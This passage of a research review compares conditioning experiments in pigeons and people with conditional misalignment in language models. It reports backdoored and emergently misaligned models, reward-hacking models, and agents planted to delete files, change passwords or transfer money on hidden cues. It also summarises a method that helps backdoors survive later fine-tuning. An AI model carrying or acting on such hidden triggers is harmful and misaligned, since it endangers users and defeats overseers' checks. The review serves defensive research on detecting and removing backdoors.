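An occasion setter can also lose its power, and the context may control that loss too. Baeyens and colleagues summarize experiments from 1986 in which Rescorla first trained pigeons on a task where a target brought food only after a cue. He then gave them different kinds of further training:

| Further training | Cue's power over its original target |
|---|---|
| Cue alone, without food | Unchanged |
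| Cue and original target, without food | Much weaker |
| Food after the target alone but not after cue and target | Much weaker |
| Cue and a separately trained target that had brought food, now without food | Much weaker |
| Cue and a target that was new or had signaled no food, without food | Unchanged |
| Food after the target both with and without the cue | Unchanged |

The cue weakened only when no food followed it *and* the animal had reason to expect food from the target. Baeyens and colleagues explain that the cue carries information about what will follow the target. Presenting the cue alone does not contradict that information.

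Researchers tested this in people with a computer game. Participants shot at Martians by pressing the space bar, but had to stop when an enemy shield was about to appear. A target, such as a background pattern, signaled the shield only when it followed a cue, such as a sound. The researchers changed the context by varying the Martians' colors and whether they filled the screen in rows or columns.

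In the first experiment, 48 students learned two such tasks. The shield then stopped appearing after cue X and its target, while cue Y appeared alone, also without the shield. Both cues lost their effect, which was unexpected for Y. Among participants who underwent this extinction in a new display, the cues regained some of their effect when the original display returned. The researchers suspected that people had treated the two cues as equivalent, but participants might instead have concluded that the shield was no longer in use.

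The second experiment ruled out that simple explanation by continuing Y's task throughout. Of another 48 students, half saw X with its target and no shield, and half saw X alone. Only the first group stopped responding reliably to X and its target. Some of this response also returned in the original display. The response to the pair clearly increased, but the difference between responses to the target with and without X did not increase significantly (p < .10). The evidence for renewal of modulation is therefore good but not conclusive.

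After this extinction, Y still made participants respond to X's target, so the target's own link had survived at least in part, and X must have lost much of its influence over that link. Yet X still increased the response to Y's target, which it had not done in the first experiment. By analogy, retraining a model on a cue with one kind of harmful question may leave the cue's effect on other harmful questions intact.

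### Benign training after harmful training

Developers often try to repair a misaligned model by training it on ordinary helpful conversations. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat. Unlike in their mixing experiments, the chat examples came only after the insecure code.

After training on 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to the standard questions and did about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. But with the Python-string instruction, it gave harmful answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it, mainly to two of the eight questions. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, with a different set of harmless examples, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 chat examples.

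The difference is small in absolute terms. The researchers collected 2,400 answers, 100 to each of eight questions from each of three models, so 0.41% is about ten harmful answers and a tenth of that is about one. The consistency across models is more convincing than the exact ratio.

The chat training may not have weakened the cue's effect, measured in log-odds. In an earlier experiment that Dubiński and colleagues cite, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave harmful answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled the coding examples, an increase of 2.0 in log-odds. After the chat training, the cue raised the rate from 0.04% to 0.41%, an increase of 2.3. The harmless examples may therefore have lowered the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 6 with or without the cue. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different prompts and the 0.04% rate depends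 on about one answer.

A direct trigger that adds a fixed amount to log-odds would produce this pattern. A modulator could also produce it if the chat training suppressed the links between the questions and harmful answers without removing them, because the cue could then lift that suppression. If the training had removed the links, a pure modulator would have no links to act on.

According to Dubiński and colleagues, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that much more of an unwanted behavior can remain after training to remove it. MacDiarmid's team started with models that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on their training tasks. Safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some *agentic* tests, in which the model carries out a task in several steps.

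Both results look like ABA renewal. The model learns the harmful behavior in one context (coding or agentic work), unlearns it in another (chat), and misbehaves again when the first context returns. But the animal experiments use the same tone throughout, whereas chat training and agentic tests use different requests. The safety training may not have generalized to the agentic requests. A closer comparison would use the same request in both settings during training and testing.

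Testing the model in a third setting, as in an ABC design, would also help. Suppose a developer trains away harmful answers in plain chat, then tests the model in a format that appeared in neither stage of training, such as a letter or a table. If the harmful answers return there, the original cue can't be responsible. The model may have learned to behave well specifically in plain chat, which would make the chat format a negative occasion setter or an inhibitor. *Don't Inoculate Everything* found signs of a similar problem when all the clean examples had the same assistant prompt.

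Spontaneous recovery has no direct counterpart in models, because waiting doesn't change a model's weights, but reinstatement and rapid reacquisition suggest useful tests. A developer could fine-tune the repaired model on a few harmful examples from an unrelated subject and check whether the old behavior returns with its cue. The original model should get the same examples for comparison, since they may be harmful enough to change any model.

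### Counter-examples in the context window

A model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without any training. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to show the Hitler persona that appears only with formatting tags, then put ordinary assistant answers in the prompt as counter-examples. One counter-example was a question about wearing glasses, with the answer that an AI has no physical form.

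Without counter-examples, the tagged model answered as Hitler 60% of the time. Counter-examples with the tags reduced this to 0%, but counter-examples without the tags increased it to 72%. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the model keeps separate beliefs about its identity for prompts with and without the tags. If so, evidence that it is an ordinary assistant in one format would not be evidence about its identity in the other, and might even make the two beliefs differ more.

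The drop to 0% is large, but the rise from 60% to 72% may be due to chance. The setup calls for 100 answers per condition, from five questions asked 20 times each. If these rates come from samples of that size, the rise is not quite significant at the usual 5% level, so it is safer to conclude only that untagged counter-examples didn't help.

The tagged counter-examples combined the cue with biographical questions close to those that bring out the persona, so they could have weakened a direct trigger, a modulator or a compound. Tagged examples about unrelated topics, such as unit conversion, would help separate a trigger from a modulator. Even then, the model might just be copying the style of earlier answers with the same tags.

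Berczi and colleagues show that prompts alone can create this kind of separation. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B with a mixture of tagged facts about Hitler and untagged answers from an ordinary assistant. The model took on the Hitler persona when a question had tags and stayed much closer to an ordinary assistant when it did not. Tagging the assistant's answers instead reversed the pattern. The tagged counter-examples may have worked in GPT-4.1 partly because the model learned from the prompt in this way, regardless of what fine-tuning had taught it about the tags.

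The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 to show the persona without tags. After two passes through the training data, it answered as Hitler 71% of the time, and counter-examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment on unrelated questions. After five passes it did so 99% of the time, and counter-examples recovered only 14%. They describe this with an equation in which the log-odds of a persona are the sum of a starting value, a contribution from fine-tuning and a contribution from the prompt:

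log-odds = prior + Δ_fine-tuning + Δ_prompt

After more fine-tuning, the prompt must have a larger effect to overcome the trained behavior. However, a single prompt term in the equation can't describe the tagged model, because the same kind of answer had very different effects with and without the tags. The equation would need a separate term for each format, or an interaction between the tags and the counter-examples.

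In models that had gone through only one or two passes, four or eight counter-examples temporarily made the persona more common. Berczi and colleagues suspect that the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data and so cued the persona before the content of the answers could counteract it.

The counter-examples did not change the model's weights. They resemble the extinction trials of an animal experiment, but their effect lasts only while they are in the prompt. A new conversation without them would start again at 60%. If a developer added tagged counter-examples to every prompt, that could protect users, but it would not remove the persona.

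### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known evidence that conditional behaviors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to behave helpfully until a cue appeared, which could be as ordinary as the current year in a system prompt (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). Some of these backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and *adversarial training*, in which researchers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them.

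If a model already behaves well on requests without the cue, safety training on those requests has little to correct. It makes good behavior slightly more likely there and may leave the response to the cue unchanged. Adversarial training can fail for a different reason. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, cite the finding that it may teach a model to recognize its cue more precisely. Prompts that resemble the cue would then serve as near misses that help the model tell the real cue apart. The behavior would be expected to survive such training whether the cue is a trigger, a modulator or a compound.

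Later experiments in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* and *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* showed that removal can be easy if the training includes the right cue. So the results from 2024 don't show that backdoors are permanent, although neither later study tested for renewal in the sense used in the animal experiments.

An attacker can also help a backdoor survive several rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, using a 2026 method cited by Huang and colleagues. The attacker chooses harmful examples whose gradients point in much the same direction as those of ordinary examples, so that later training on ordinary tasks does less to undo the backdoor.

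### Which examples should remove which kind of cue

The four kinds of training example that can make a behavior conditional can also help remove it, if all their answers are now ordinary. The table shows what the animal experiments and the three accounts suggest for a behavior that already appears only with its cue.

| Training examples | Direct trigger | Modulator | Compound cue |
|---|---|---|---|
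| Linked requests without the cue | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Cue with unrelated requests | Removed | Little change | Partly weakened |
| Cue with one kind of linked request | Hidden for that request, partly intact for others | Removed for that request, perhaps not for others | Mostly removed for that request |
| Cue with many linked and unrelated requests | Mostly removed | Mostly removed | Mostly removed |

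The first row may be too pessimistic for models that misbehave to some extent without the cue. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, training on harmless chat greatly reduced harmful answers even when the Python instruction was present. The model initially had a strong tendency to misbehave regardless of the cue, which this training could correct, but little of that tendency was left to correct once the model behaved well in ordinary chat.

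The third row is easy to overlook. Suppose a cue is a direct trigger with a strength of 1, a linked request has a strength of 0, and the two are equally noticeable. When the developer trains on the pair with ordinary answers, the Rescorla–Wagner rule lowers both strengths equally, until the cue is at 0.5 and the request is at −0.5. Their sum is 0, so the behavior seems to be gone. But the cue would still produce half the response with a new request, because the original request has become inhibitory and only cancels the cue's remaining strength when the two appear together.

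Training on more kinds of request reduces this problem. If n kinds appear equally often with the cue, each request takes on part of the inhibition, and the cue ends at

V_cue = 1 / (n + 1)

After retraining with one kind of request, the cue keeps half its strength, compared with a fifth after four kinds and a tenth after nine. A language model doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the calculation shows why good results on the retraining requests can be misleading even for a simple trigger.

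When the cue is a modulator, the choice of training requests matters at least as much as their number. In Rescorla's experiments with pigeons, a cue lost its influence only when it came before a target that the pigeons expected to bring food. Training on nine kinds of harmless request, such as unit conversions and spelling questions, should therefore remove most of a trigger's effect but little of a modulator's. To weaken a modulator, the developer would need requests that already tend somewhat to bring out the bad behavior. In one of Rescorla's experiments, a separately trained target also worked, so the training may not need to include the exact request that caused the problem.

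No experiment on models has directly compared these kinds of training. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* put the cue in the middle of varied texts, which is closest to the fourth row, while safety training without the cue belongs in the first. Berczi and colleagues compared tagged and untagged counter-examples, which correspond to the third and first rows, but only as examples in the prompt. Retraining copies of the same model, each on a different row of the table, and then testing them on new requests would show which kind of training is needed.

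The developer should also vary the context. In the 2013 study of people, extinction in several contexts reduced the return of the response. For a model, the retraining examples would use different system prompts, formats and positions in a conversation, so that no single feature of the data becomes a sign that good behavior is required. The developer should keep some formats out of the training to use in ABC tests. Animal research gives good reason to expect that varying the context would help, but nobody appears to have tested it on a fine-tuned cue.

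### When the cue is unknown

A developer can't put a cue in the training data without knowing what it is. Huang and colleagues tested a workaround in which the developer installs a second backdoor with a known cue, then trains the model to ignore that cue, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

One study used Qwen3-8B as an agent that could call tools to handle files, calendars and bank accounts. The cues included a location such as Reykjavik, a range of internet addresses, and a request in French or formal English. The planted actions included deleting a directory, changing a password and transferring money. During training, the model also learned to announce, before acting, that it had detected the cue, so the researchers could measure recognition of the cue separately from the harmful action.

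In 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. In the other cases, the original backdoor survived in full or in part, or it was *rerouted*, meaning that its cue now produced the second backdoor's action. The original action never persisted in full when both cues were of the same type, such as two locations. Those cues shared an announcement, so the second backdoor may have replaced the action that followed that announcement.

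Further training then taught the model to behave well when the second cue appeared. In one version, the model just completed the user's task, and the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. In the other, the model announced the cue and refused the harmful action before continuing with the task. This version worked in 14 of 18 cases, and the model still always recognized the second cue, although it no longer carried out the action.

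Rerouting and refusal both show that a cue can still control one part of a behavior after another part has changed. This resembles counterconditioning, but it doesn't show that the cue is a modulator. These backdoors were meant to work whatever task the user requested, so a cue that directly triggers the announcement, followed by a learned action, would be enough to explain the results.

Backdoors were harder to erase when a model had several. When the researchers installed two to four at once, adding another erased only about 36% of the originals. But training the model to ignore one of the original cues reduced the other original backdoors to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. As with the eight three-word cues described earlier, the model may have learned to ignore odd cues in general.

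The method is promising, but all the experiments used one model and one set of tasks. The researchers did not test an accidental cue like the Python instruction, which affects a broad tendency to give harmful answers. Teaching a model to ignore a strange location might have no effect on that tendency. The researchers also examined one repaired model's activations and found traces of the original cue in the middle layers, even though the model behaved normally. Retraining the model on a few of the old examples would show whether these traces make the backdoor easier to restore.

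When a cue is accidental, the developer usually has the training data, which the victim of a planted backdoor lacks. Dubiński and colleagues suggest widening the standard tests or using the program that Murray and colleagues built to find unintended behaviors. A developer could also list the features that set the suspect examples apart, such as their format, topic or system prompt, and add each one to ordinary test questions. Any feature that brings out the behavior can go into the retraining data. Even if none does, the developer can't be sure that the model is safe, because the cue may be a combination of features or may work only with requests that the tests left out.
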